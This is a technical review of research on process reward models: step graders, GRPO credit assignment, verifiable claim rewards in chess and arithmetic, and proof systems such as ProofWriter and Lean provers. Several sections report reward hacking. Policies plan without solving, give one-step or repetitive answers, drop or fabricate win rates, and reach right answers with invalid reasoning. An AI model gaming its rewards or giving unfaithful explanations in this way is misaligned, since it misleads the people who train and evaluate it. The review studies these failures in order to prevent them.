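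Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained step graders without an answer key. One model wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems, and a second model checked every solution 16 times. For each step, the researchers took the majority judgement, then picked one check that agreed with the majority on every step. A 14-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the selected checks scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 63.9 for a model trained on single checks and 66.4 for one trained on checks that had used the correct answer. The last difference is small, but Rahman and colleagues plausibly attribute it to the tendency of a checker that knows the answer to pass flawed steps in solutions that reach it and fault sound steps in solutions that don't.

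The researchers also labelled 788 steps without seeing the models' labels. The majority vote matched their labels on 89% of the steps, and single checks matched on 76%. Voting removes errors that vary from one check to the next, but it reinforces errors that most checks share. If each check independently catches a certain mistake 70% of the time, a majority of 16 catches it about 93% of the time, but if each catches it only 40% of the time, the majority catches it 14% of the time. Voting would therefore approve a false step that looks familiar to the checking model more often than a single check would.

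The version of this grader that explained each judgement scored 65.7 at finding errors, slightly below the version that only gave labels, but it provided better rewards for training another model.

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, dispensed with written checks as well as answers. They put a plus or minus sign after each step of a solution and read off the probability that a language model gives to each sign. The score for a first error at step $j$ is

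$$S(j) = \log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^+,$$

where $p_t^+$ and $p_t^-$ are the probabilities of a plus and a minus after step $t$. For the three steps of the cancelling solution, suppose the model gives a plus the probabilities 0.95, 0.30 and 0.80. An error at step 2 then has probability 0.95 × 0.70 ≈ 0.67, and no error has probability 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.80 ≈ 0.23. The method scores many solutions in one long text, so that the signs on earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones, and trains a grader to choose the positions that maximise the joint score. Without a correction, the joint score could become misleadingly high when every solution had its error at the same position.

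Their grader averaged about 48 on ProcessBench, above the 37 for the same language model judging solutions one at a time but well below the 73.5 for Qwen's filtered grader. When choosing among eight solutions, though, it got 60.1%, about the same as nine graders trained with step labels or answer keys, which got between 60.0% and 60.8%. Gadetsky and colleagues take this as evidence that a grader can be useful without locating errors precisely, which is true if its user only needs right answers. The similar scores also fit Zhang and colleagues' complaint that choosing answers is a poor test of whether a grader can judge steps.

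### Learning to locate errors from verdicts alone

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a very low ProcessBench score for a grader trained on automatically generated labels, and concludes that step annotations remain particularly important for finding errors. Another result suggests that a grader that reasons before labeling steps can do without these annotations. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) had a model read a solution, reason in writing, label each step, and finally predict whether the answer was right. The model earned a reward of 1 if that final prediction was correct and 0 otherwise, and nobody checked its step labels.

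After training on 3,200 solutions, a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model improved from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench. An ordinary chat model of the same size improved from 63.8 to 77.7. Qwen's largest filtered grader, with 72 billion parameters, scored 78.3, and GPT-5.4, prompted as a judge, scored 79.4. Two older methods that also learned only from outcomes, but without written reasoning, scored 45.3 and 41.5 even with 197,000 training solutions.

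Fan and colleagues explain the effect with an inequality. Let $Y$ be the true step labels, $D$ the true outcome, $Z$ the judge's written thinking, and $R$ what the network has represented before it starts to write. If the verdict is wrong with probability $P_e$, then

$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - h(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R).$$

The left side is the information, in bits, that the thinking adds about which steps are correct. The terms on the right are the uncertainty about the outcome before the judge starts to think, the entropy $h$ of the judge's error rate, and the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if the step labels were known. Suppose the outcome is initially a coin toss (1 bit) and the judge is wrong 10% of the time (0.47 bits). If knowing the step labels would leave 0.2 bits of uncertainty about the outcome, the thinking must contain at least 0.33 bits about the steps.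 If it would leave 0.6 bits, the right side is negative, so the inequality gives no useful minimum.

The reward still doesn't penalize a judge for accepting an invalid step that leads to a right answer. Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, so a judge that predicts a right answer earns a reward of 1 whether it accepts or faults the step. Checking the step increases the reward only in cases such as 36/64, where cancelling gives a wrong answer. The judge therefore probably learned what counts as a valid step mostly from its earlier training, and the reward strengthens its habit of checking.

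Two further experiments fit this reading. When Fan and colleagues had the chat model give labels without thinking first, training raised its ProcessBench score by only 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 when it did think. They also trained a copy of the chat model to solve problems instead of judging solutions. The copy did slightly better on one of two recent competitions and worse on the other, and its ProcessBench score fell by a point, so the improvement in judging was not a side effect of better problem-solving.

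On agent tasks, such as searching the web or handling customer requests with software tools, the gains were smaller. Fan and colleagues measured how often a judge found the first wrong action in an agent's record. Training raised the average from 43.7% to 49.1% for the 4-billion-parameter reasoning model, from 41.5% to 46.0% for an 8-billion-parameter one, and from 42.5% to 45.0% for the chat model. Results varied widely between sets of tasks. For example, the 8-billion-parameter model improved by 17.2 points on one set and lost 3.2 on another.

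In agent tasks, the outcome depends less directly on whether each action is correct. An agent asked to book a refundable hotel room might search sensibly, compare prices, and book a room without opening the cancellation policy. Each action it took was reasonable, but the booking is wrong because the agent left out a necessary one. Agents also fail by gathering too little evidence or by exploring without making progress. A judge can learn to predict such failures without learning to identify a faulty step, so the last term of the inequality is large.

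### Right verdicts for poor reasons

A judge's verdicts may improve while its assessment of the steps gets worse. Fan and colleagues saw this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older chat model. Its verdicts improved quickly, but its ability to locate errors peaked early and then declined, apparently because it had learned to detect that a solution was wrong without locating the error. A version first trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved at both. Fan and colleagues suggest that developers without step labels stop training when the verdicts stop improving and the judge's responses start to get shorter.

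Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* that reward models can reach correct verdicts for poor reasons. Similarly, a model can find an error without understanding it. Two annotators with doctoral-level training checked the trained chat model's feedback on 60 ProcessBench solutions. The feedback located the first error correctly in 47 solutions, but explained it inaccurately in nine of those. ProcessBench gives full credit for all 47, although the feedback both located and accurately explained the error in 38 of the 60.

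## What each kind of reward does to a reasoning model in training

When researchers use a grader's scores as rewards, and not just to rank finished solutions, the model learns to write whatever scores well, including text that exploits the grader's mistakes. Researchers have based rewards on answer checks, learned step graders and programs that verify individual claims, with very different effects.

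### How GRPO scores a group of answers

The usual method of outcome training is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and later used to train R1. An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward to expect at each token. GRPO replaces that prediction with the average reward of several attempts at the same question. Attempt $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the advantage

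$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)},$$

where $G$ is the number of attempts. Suppose a model makes six attempts at reducing 36/64, which equals 9/16:

| Attempt | First step | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Divide both by 2 | 9/16 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Divide both by 2 | 9/14 (a slip) | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | Divide both by 2 | 18/32 (stops early) | 0 | −1 |
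| 4 | Divide both by 4 | 9/16 | 1 | +1 |
| 5 | Divide both by 4 | 9/16 | 1 | +1 |
| 6 | Cancel the sixes | 3/4 | 0 | −1 |

The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so a right answer earns (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and a wrong one −1. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. For each token, training then maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D.$$

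Here $\rho$ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote the attempt. The clipping removes the incentive to change that probability by much more than a fraction $\epsilon$ in one round. The penalty $D$, with weight $\beta$, grows as the model moves away from a reference copy of itself.

If all $G$ attempts at a question are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the group gives no training signal. When each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, this happens with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For a question that the model solves 5% of the time, six attempts give no signal about 74% of the time. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found that a model with 1.5 billion parameters got only wrong answers on 45.6% of the questions in MATH and on 82.9% of a harder set. After a full pass through the training questions,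 the figures were still 39.9% and 78.2%.

Training on rewards may also add less ability than the scores suggest. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model reached 51.7% on MATH after reinforcement learning. Its majority votes became more accurate, but it was no more likely to get at least one of many attempts right. The model had become more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

### DeepSeek tries step rewards and drops them

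*DeepSeekMath* also adapted GRPO to step rewards. A PRM scored every step, and training normalised each score against all the step scores in the group. A token's advantage was the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later steps. In a test on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, step rewards led to higher accuracy than a single reward per solution. Both versions used learned reward models, though, so the test did not compare a step grader with an answer key.

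A year later, DeepSeek trained R1 without step rewards, which it had tried early in the project. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how research projects developed, reports DeepSeek's reasons. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. A learned step grader "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and needs its own retraining pipeline. DeepSeek also gave up on a search procedure that explored many partial solutions, because the model that evaluated them was too difficult to train.

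Retraining the reward model was already a burden in 2024, when DeepSeek updated its own on the policy's latest solutions, mixed with 10% of older data. *DeepSeek-R1* also describes reward hacking of a different learned grader that scored helpfulness. Training against that grader could raise the reward while performance on complex reasoning got worse.

The two projects graded different kinds of solutions, which helps explain the change of mind. The 2024 model wrote solutions of at most 1,024 tokens to school and competition problems. R1's chains of thought are much longer and contain false starts, so a grader would have to decide whether an abandoned idea was a mistake or a sensible attempt. "Inevitably" is still too strong, since some later runs with step graders did better than runs with answer checks alone.

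### Step rewards hidden in GRPO

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, argue that outcome training with GRPO already rewards steps. Attempts 1, 2 and 3 in the table open with the same words, so training updates those words three times, with advantages of +1, −1 and −1. The average is −1/3. Now suppose that a PRM had scored "Divide both by 2" by the share of these attempts that succeeded, which is also 1/3. Measured against the group, that score becomes

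$$\frac{1/3 - 1/2}{1/2} = -\frac{1}{3},$$

the same advantage. Sullivan and Koller prove that the two ways of calculating the update agree for every group, if the trainer updates the model once per batch and weights all tokens equally.

The hidden step rewards are estimated from rollouts, which here are the other attempts in the group, so they too can give full credit to an invalid step. They also cover only text that attempts share. When Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with groups of six attempts, only 12 of 6,700 groups had no shared opening. A single shared token counts as an opening, so this figure is weak evidence of how much text received a distinct step reward. The proportion of shared text rose steeply during training as the model's attempts became more alike.

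In this calculation, training makes the model less likely to start by dividing by 2, even though that is a valid opening and attempt 1 used it to get the right answer. Training also applies this reduction three times, because three attempts share the opening. Sullivan and Koller's correction divides each token's contribution by the number of attempts that share it, which reduces the total push against the opening from −1 to −1/3.

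They tested the correction on a small task in which a model turned left or right four times. The best path earned 1, every other path with the same first turn earned −1, and the rest earned 0.7. Under ordinary GRPO, the model found the best path early but had stopped taking it by the last 50 rounds. With the correction, it took that path 75% of the time. On five mathematics benchmarks, the correction raised a Qwen model's average from 48.4% to 55.8% in one setting and from 53.9% to 57.4% in another. The model had scored 51.8% before training, so ordinary GRPO had lowered its score in the first setting, and nearly half of the correction's gain there came from avoiding that drop. Results for a smaller Llama model were mixed.

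### How a policy exploits a step grader

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained a step grader on the human labels in PRM800K and used its scores as the reward. In one response from training, three planning steps came before six solution steps, some of which were wrong. The grader gave the wrong steps negative scores. Training then made the planning more likely and the wrong steps less likely, and the model learned to plan without solving the problem.

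The policy can exploit step rewards even when the grader has judged every step correctly. Suppose two planning steps score 0.9 each and the two solution steps that follow score −0.6 and −0.2. If each step's credit is the sum of its own score and all later ones, the four steps receive 1.0, 0.1, −0.8 and −0.2. The whole attempt earns 1.0, while a response that stopped after the planning would earn 1.8.

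Cheng and colleagues instead let the worst step determine the value of the response. If step $w$ has the lowest score, step $t$ gets the credit

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t,\ldots,r_n) & t \le w,\\ 0 & t > w.\end{cases}$$

The four steps now receive −0.6, −0.6, −0.6 and 0, so the planning gets no reward by itself. The training code uses a smooth approximation that gives low scores more weight. When Cheng and colleagues summed the step scores, training collapsed almost immediately. With the worst-step rule, training needed only 30% as many updates to reach about the same accuracy as training on answer checks. Mixing in 10% answer-checked rewards produced their best model, which averaged 53.3% on five mathematics benchmarks.

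The policies found other exploits, such as responses with only one step or none. Answer checks also failed in some runs. The checker accepted long, repetitive responses as correct, and training collapsed within five updates.

Cheng and colleagues say that summing step scores is the main cause of reward hacking in models trained on them. That fits their runs, but DeepSeek summed normalised step scores in 2024 and saw an improvement. Agrawal and colleagues also sum later scores, and their results suggest that summing matters less than whether an answer check determines when the step grader's scores count.

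Their method, VeriGate, uses ordinary GRPO whenever a group contains both right and wrong answers. If every answer is wrong, it switches to the step grader, subtracting the group's average from each accumulated score. If every answer is right, it ignores the grader. The table gives the average accuracy of their 1.5-billion-parameter model on six mathematics tests:

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
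| Answer check only | 24.8% |
| Product of step scores, no answer check | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, only when all answers are wrong | 26.7% |
| Accumulated step scores, no answer check | 21.7% |
| Accumulated step scores, only when all answers are wrong | 27.8% |

The gate made a much larger difference than the way of combining the scores. The gain of about 20% over answer checks that Agrawal and colleagues report is an average of relative improvements, and most of it comes from one small test on which accuracy rose from 15.1% to 27.7%. Average accuracy rose by 3.0 percentage points. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it rose by 1.6 points.

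Without the gate, multiplying the step scores trained the policy to do well with only one grader. On a set of hard questions, its responses averaged 0.51 from the grader used in training and 0.03 from another grader, trained by the Math-Shepherd method. The responses followed a tidy numbered format and restated the problem at length, but contained basic errors. VeriGate's responses averaged 0.20 from the training grader and 0.14 from the other. Both policies got fewer than 2% of these questions right, so VeriGate's higher score from the second grader is only weak evidence of sounder reasoning.

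Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every accumulated score, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves VeriGate's advantages unchanged. This blocks some exploits, but it doesn't cover a policy that earns a small bonus on every step. These bonuses accumulate, raising the totals most where many steps remain, so a longer response could gain from them. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes PRMs as more prone to length hacking than outcome reward models. But it attributes the outcome models' resistance to their use of known answers, an advantage that a learned model that predicts correctness doesn't share with an answer check.

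A trainer with an answer key can also derive step rewards without a separate grader. *Discovering Process–Outcome Credit in Multi-Step LLM Reasoning* (2026) rewards a step for making the known answer more probable to the model itself. Let $\ell_k$ be the average log-probability of the answer's tokens after step $k$, and $\ell_0$ the value before the first step. The reward is

$$g_k = \max\big(0,\ \ell_k - \max(\ell_0,\ldots,\ell_{k-1})\big).$$

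If the values run −3, −1, −2, −1, the three steps earn 2, 0 and 0. A step earns credit only if it raises the value to a new high, so the model cannot gain by lowering the value and then restoring it. Like rollout labels, though, this reward measures progress towards the answer, not whether a step is valid.

### Rewards for claims that a program can check

In some tasks, a program can check the intermediate claims as reliably as the answer. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, used chess, where the engine Stockfish can evaluate any position. The model had to analyse candidate moves and choose one.

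They first trained models to imitate 10,000 synthetic analyses built from Stockfish's evaluations. Each analysis covers three moves. For each move, it gives any capture, check or forced mate, the likely continuation, the advantage in pawns and the percentage chance of winning. It ends with the chosen move. The fixed format lets a simple program find every claim.

Two versions of GRPO then started from the same imitation-trained model. The outcome-only version rewarded the chosen move, using a small network's estimate of the chance of winning after it. The other version, verifiable process supervision (VPS), used

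$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{move}} + \lambda \sum_k w_k r_k,$$

where $r_k$ is the reward for one type of claim and the weights $w_k$ add up to 1. A stated win rate earned full credit within 0.1 percentage points of Stockfish's figure and nothing if it was off by 10 points or more. A claim about a capture had to name the right piece and square. The model also earned credit for consistency, which meant choosing the move to which its own analysis gave the highest win rate.

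The weight on each type of claim changed during training, so that the types the model got wrong most often counted for more. Each weight was proportional to $\exp((1-\mu_k)/T)$, subject to a minimum, where $\mu_k$ is the recent average reward for claims of type $k$. The models soon learned to recognise checks, and the weight for that task fell to the minimum. Predicting the continuation was the hardest task and ended with the largest weight.

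| Model | Training | Best move found | Average win-rate error | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Imitation only | 21.2% | 31.0 points | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Then outcome-only | 53.4% | 45.2 points | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Then VPS | 53.6% | 21.8 points | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Imitation only | 21.5% | 34.6 points | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Then outcome-only | 54.1% | 73.2 points | 31.2% |
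| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Then VPS | 54.5% | 28.6 points | 98.5% |

Outcome-only training made both models much better at finding good moves but much worse at explaining them. It raised the win-rate error by up to 112%, and Kim and colleagues' figures show that it cut consistency by up to 69%. The Llama model usually chose a move that its own analysis did not rate highest. VPS found as many best moves as outcome-only training and reduced the win-rate error by up to 30% compared with imitation alone.

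Kim and colleagues count a missing win rate as an error of 100 points, so part of the measured decline after outcome-only training comes from omitted win rates. After this training, a 4-billion-parameter model found the best move 54.6% of the time but had an average error of 100 points and zero consistency, probably because it had stopped stating win rates. Kim and colleagues noticed that outcome-trained models often omitted win rates or gave nearly the same one for every move. The models also made false claims, such as announcing a forced mate in ten with a win rate above 99.99% when no such mate existed.

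VPS also had an advantage on these measures because it rewarded much the same things that the researchers measured afterwards. The researchers also had three language models rate analyses from 1 to 5, comparing VPS with an outcome-only model of equal accuracy. VPS averaged 3.42 against 2.58 for Qwen, and 3.27 against 2.27 for Llama. The outcome-only models in this test had skipped the imitation stage, so the gap reflects both the claim rewards and having learned the format. One person also rated 50 analyses, and those ratings broadly agreed with the ratings from one of the language models.

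A language model worked less well as the source of the process reward. When Kim and colleagues rewarded analyses that GPT-4o-mini rated highly, the policy tended to think out loud in an informal style, and other judges rated its analyses below those from VPS. The GPT-4o-mini judge also added about 25% to training time, compared with about 3% for checking claims against stored Stockfish evaluations.

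They also altered the analyses to see whether the model's chosen move would change. Changing the order of the win rates changed the move in 93.6% of positions for VPS, compared with 41.5% after outcome-only training from the same starting point. So the VPS model's answer depends on what it has written. But the consistency reward had trained it to pick the move with the highest stated win rate. A model could settle on a move first, write a high win rate for it, and still respond to the altered text. The test therefore cannot show that the analysis faithfully describes how the model found the move.

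### The replication in mathematics

Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison on GSM8K with a 600-million-parameter model. A program checked whether each written calculation was correct and whether the final answer matched the result reached in the working.

| Training | Right answers | True calculations | Answer matches working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 44.6% | 63.8% | 82.1% |
| Then outcome-only | 76.0% | 65.8% | 62.1% |
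| Then VPS | 76.3% | 90.5% | 88.9% |

Outcome-only training again improved the answers and made the working less consistent with them. According to the paper's abstract, it also made the arithmetic worse, but in this run the share of true calculations rose slightly. The share fell only in a second run, which started from a base model without reasoning training. There, outcome-only training lowered it from 66.9% to 61.8%, while VPS raised it to 97.4%. Rewarding true calculations alone improved the arithmetic about as much as VPS did but left consistency at its level after imitation training, so the two checks had separate effects.

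A correct calculation can still be the wrong step for the problem. For example, "3 × 4 = 12" passes the check even if the problem requires adding 3 and 4. The chess verifier tests claims about the position itself, so it comes closer to checking whether the reasoning is sound.

### Why correct steps sometimes teach less

In *Reasoning Core*, Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026) report a result that seems to contradict the case for supervising steps. They built programs that generate reasoning problems with their solutions, and for some tasks they trained models to imitate either a compact answer or a full record of the algorithm that computes it. In the graph problems, for example, the record included every stage of a standard shortest-path search, with each updated distance.

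Although the records were correct, models consistently learned less from them than from the answers alone. This held even when both versions had the same training budget and when the records were shortened. Sileo and colleagues suggest that seeing how a route takes shape as a whole may be a more transferable skill than reproducing the solver's bookkeeping. They caution that the result does not mean training on worked reasoning is harmful in general.

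Much of the conflict comes from how Sileo and colleagues evaluated their models. They measured how well a model predicted ordinary web text and performed on language tasks chosen because they were not algorithmic, rather than how well it found paths. A detailed search record could be excellent practice for searching graphs but a poor use of tokens for improving on those measures. The theorems on learning from worked chains, by contrast, concern models tested on the task they were trained on. Sileo and colleagues also trained by imitation, so the model copied every operation, even unnecessary ones. Kim and colleagues' models wrote their own analyses, and the claims that earned rewards, such as win rates, bore directly on the choice of move.

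Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) found in *Reward Granularity in RLVR* that step rewards improved answers but not reasoning. They trained a 500-million-parameter model on GSM8K with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The step reward was the share of the model's steps that matched an intermediate result in the reference solution, with a penalty for responses more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. They checked whether the model's reasoning was valid on 45 questions.

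| Reward | Right answers | Valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 60% |
| 50% steps, 50% answer | 57.4% | not given |
| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49.3% | not given |
| Answer only | 53.8% | 40% |

The model trained on step rewards alone produced valid reasoning least often, and its reasoning length differed most from the reference, by an average of 6.5 steps compared with 3.6 for answer-only training. It often repeated steps or contradicted itself. These results are the opposite of the abstract's claim that step rewards lead to more valid steps and reasoning closer to the reference length. The valid-reasoning figures come from few questions (22% is ten out of 45), but they are consistent with what the reward measured. It checked whether a number belonged somewhere in the reference solution, and a response can include several such numbers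 without connecting them.

The higher accuracy can also be explained by the step reward's use of intermediate results from the human-written solution, which the answer-only model never received. On a problem that a small model rarely solves, getting two of four intermediate results right still earned some reward, while an answer check gave zero.

VPS avoided the incoherence by always rewarding the answer, and by rewarding the link between the analysis and the choice as well as the separate claims. Palandye and colleagues also got their best reasoning from a mixture that put some weight on the answer. But their mixture with 10% of the weight on steps did worse than rewarding answers alone, so adding a second reward does not always help. Kim and colleagues also had an unusually good checker in Stockfish, whose evaluation of a position does not depend on how persuasively the model writes about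 it. Stockfish can confirm any line of analysis whose claims are accurate, whereas checking against a reference solution credits only the intermediate results that its author happened to use, and a learned grader can be fooled by style.

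## Models that write proofs

Stockfish can evaluate each claim about a chess position, but it does not test whether one claim follows from another. A proof fails if any step does not follow from what came before. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers built language models that deduced in explicit steps, partly so that people could check each inference and partly so that the answer would depend on the steps. Later models write proofs in a formal language that a program can check, or in ordinary language for another model to grade.

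### Two ways to prove that Charlie is quiet

Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020), in *ProofWriter*, trained models to answer questions from short lists of facts and rules in English. One list includes these five sentences:

- Charlie is blue.
- Charlie is big.
- If someone is blue then they are kind.
- Kind people are young.
- If someone is big and young then they are quiet.

The question is whether Charlie is quiet. He is blue, so he is kind, which means he is young. Because he is both young and big, he is quiet.

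One design of ProofWriter reads the list and the question, then writes the answer followed by the whole proof. The other reads only the list and writes one new fact, such as "Charlie is kind", along with the fact and the rule that support it. A program adds the new fact to the list and runs the model again, and the model may now write "Charlie is young". The program repeats this until the model derives nothing new. It then looks for "Charlie is quiet" among the derived facts and puts the proof together from the recorded steps.

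Tafjord and colleagues trained both designs on problems that needed at most three steps in a row, then tested them on problems that needed more. A proof counted as correct only if it exactly matched a valid one.

| Steps in a row | Right answers, whole proof at once | Right answers, one fact at a time | Correct proofs, whole proof at once | Correct proofs, one fact at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
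| 3 | 99.2% | 99.7% | 93.4% | 90.4% |
| 4 | 95.4% | 99.7% | 69.9% | 88.9% |
| 5 | 72.9% | 98.9% | 27.4% | 87.8% |

On five-step problems, the first design gave a right answer with a wrong proof at least 45% of the time. It struggled because these problems were longer than the ones it had trained on. After training on five-step problems, it got 89.3% of those proofs right, slightly more than the one-fact design, which had trained on problems of at most three steps. The one-fact design only has to learn a single step, which it repeats to build a longer proof.

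The designs also differ in what their proofs are evidence of. The whole-proof model writes "True" before it writes the proof, so the proof is a post-hoc explanation, and the network may have reached the answer in some other way. In the one-fact design, the program can answer "True" only if the model has already derived "Charlie is quiet", and the proof records how it did so. Tafjord and colleagues tested whole proofs afterwards by asking the model about each step separately. On five-step problems, only 13.8% of questions had a correct proof that passed this test. Passing shows that the model accepts each step, but not that it used those steps to reach its answer.

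Even the one-fact design doesn't guarantee that the model used the rule it cites. The model reads the entire list at each step, so it could arrive at "Charlie is young" by some shortcut and then cite a rule that fits. The design is also wasteful, because it derives everything it can before looking for the answer, and some lists in the tests had 21 consequences.

### Hiding the question from the reasoner

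*Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) narrowed the gap inside each step by splitting the step between two calls to a language model. The first call receives the question and selects a few statements from the list. It can only score existing statements, so it cannot invent one. The second call receives the selected statements but not the question, and writes what follows from them. Given "Charlie is blue" and the rule about blue people, it can write that Charlie is kind, but it cannot adjust its conclusion to suit the question. A follow-up, *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022), kept the restriction on what the first call may select.

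Creswell and colleagues call the resulting record causal because each step depends on the one before. They place ordinary chain of thought between such a record and a post-hoc explanation, since nothing forces the answer to depend on the reasoning. On ten sets of logic problems, a model with 7 billion parameters got 58.75% right with their method, 41.32% with chain of thought, and 2.94% when it answered directly. A model 40 times as large got 44.03% with chain of thought.

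However, the record does not show why the model made its selections. If the list mentions a white lion and a green lion, and the question asks about the colour of a third, a reader can see which lion the model generalised from but not why it chose that one.

### Proof trees for science questions

The rule lists came from templates, and real questions are less tidy. *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) introduced EntailmentBank, a set of 1,840 proof trees for grade-school science questions. Each tree combines known facts into intermediate conclusions that lead to the answer. For example, "a mirror is a kind of reflective object" and a rule about reflective objects support a conclusion about light hitting a mirror. Three trained students wrote the trees, taking about 20 minutes per question.

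The researchers gave a model the question and its correct answer and asked it to produce the tree. When the model received only the facts it needed, 35.3% of its trees matched the reference tree perfectly. With irrelevant facts mixed in, 25.6% did, and when the system had to find the facts in a large collection, only 2.9% did. These scores understate how many trees were valid, because the same facts can often support several valid trees. People who judged 50 trees from the easiest task accepted 58% of them, while automatic scoring accepted about 36% on that task.

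Because the model already had the answer, its trees could justify that answer but couldn't show how a model had found it. Seeing the answer also made models more likely to invent steps towards it. *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search* (Yang, Deng and Chen, 2022) gives an example in which the model had to show that the next new moon will occur on June 30, from the premises that a new moon is a phase of the moon and that a phase recurs after 28 days. The earlier model concluded that the next new moon will occur 28 days after June 2, a date that appears in neither premise.

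Hiding the answer keeps models from inventing steps to reach it, but they then tend to derive valid facts that don't help prove it. NLProofS, a system by Yang and colleagues, gives the answer to the model that proposes steps. A separate verifier scores each step and is given only that step's premises and conclusion. Each conclusion in a proof tree gets the lowest score among its own step and the steps that support it, so one bad step gives the whole proof a low score. The system searches for the tree with the highest score.

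When irrelevant facts were mixed in, NLProofS raised the share of perfect trees from 27.7%, for the best earlier system, to 33.3%. The verifier accounts for only part of the gain, since the system still got 31.9% without the verifier's scores. In another test, the researchers made the verifier give full marks to every step in the reference tree, which added only 0.8 points. Adding the reference steps to the model's proposed candidates added 29.2 points, so the main difficulty was proposing the right step, which a checker can't do for a model.

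This helps explain why free-form reasoning overtook these systems. As language models improved, they became better at thinking of steps, and in a chain of thought they can bring in facts that nobody supplied, abandon an approach and write as many steps as a problem needs. Selection-Inference needed a list of everything relevant and ran for a fixed number of steps. Free-form reasoning was also easier to train, because a developer with an answer key can train on millions of attempts without paying someone to spend 20 minutes on each tree. However, it doesn't guarantee that the answer depends on the written steps, as the earlier systems did.

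### Lean checks every inference

Lean is a programming language and proof checker. When a user states a theorem, Lean displays the goals, which are the statements left to prove. The user applies tactics, which are programs that simplify a goal, split it into parts or prove it. When no goals remain, a small core program called the kernel checks the complete proof down to the axioms.

In a proof assistant, a single arithmetic tactic can prove that 16/64 equals 1/4. The proof assistant would reject "cancel the sixes" unless someone first proved that cancelling matching digits always preserves a fraction's value. It doesn't, since cancelling the sixes in 36/64 gives 3/4, but 36/64 equals 9/16.

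Developers usually reward a model only for the finished proof, based on whether Lean accepts it. This is outcome supervision, but Lean checks every step of the proof. An accepted proof can't contain trace error, because a single invalid step makes the proof fail. The credit-assignment problem remains, since a proof with 40 sound tactics and one faulty one gets the same reward as nonsense. The chain of thought that the model writes before the proof receives no separate grade.

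*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a prover from Google DeepMind. Its network reads the current goals, suggests tactics, and estimates how much work remains. A search program tries the suggestions in Lean and concentrates on the most promising branches. Each tactic subtracts one point, so a proof of 12 tactics in a row scores −12. If a goal splits into independent parts that take 3 and 5 more tactics, the score from there is −5, because only the longest part counts. The penalty is the same for every tactic, so it rewards short proofs regardless of how useful each step is.

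People had written far too few problems in Lean to train AlphaProof, so a language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements. Even mistranslated problems were useful for practice, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove them. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trained on variants of each problem. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), it solved three of the five non-geometry problems. Together with a separate geometry system, it reached a silver medallist's score after several days of computation.

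Unlike AlphaProof, which goes straight from goals to tactics, the model in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) reasons in words first. For its first training examples, a general-purpose model broke each theorem into smaller claims and wrote a Lean outline with gaps, which a smaller prover filled. In reinforcement learning, the main model writes a chain of thought followed by a Lean proof, and receives a reward of 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 otherwise. Early in training, another reward encourages the proof to include the smaller claims from the outline. A false remark in the chain of thought does not lower the reward if the proof that follows is valid.

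### Rewards for single tactics

Lean also reports where a failed proof goes wrong, which provides process supervision automatically. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) uses these reports in training. In a failed proof, each tactic before the first error gets a score of −0.05, and every tactic from the error onwards gets −0.1. In a successful proof, every tactic gets 1. Kim and Yun subtract the group's success rate from each score and add the result to the usual GRPO advantage, but only at the tactic's first token, which usually names the tactic.

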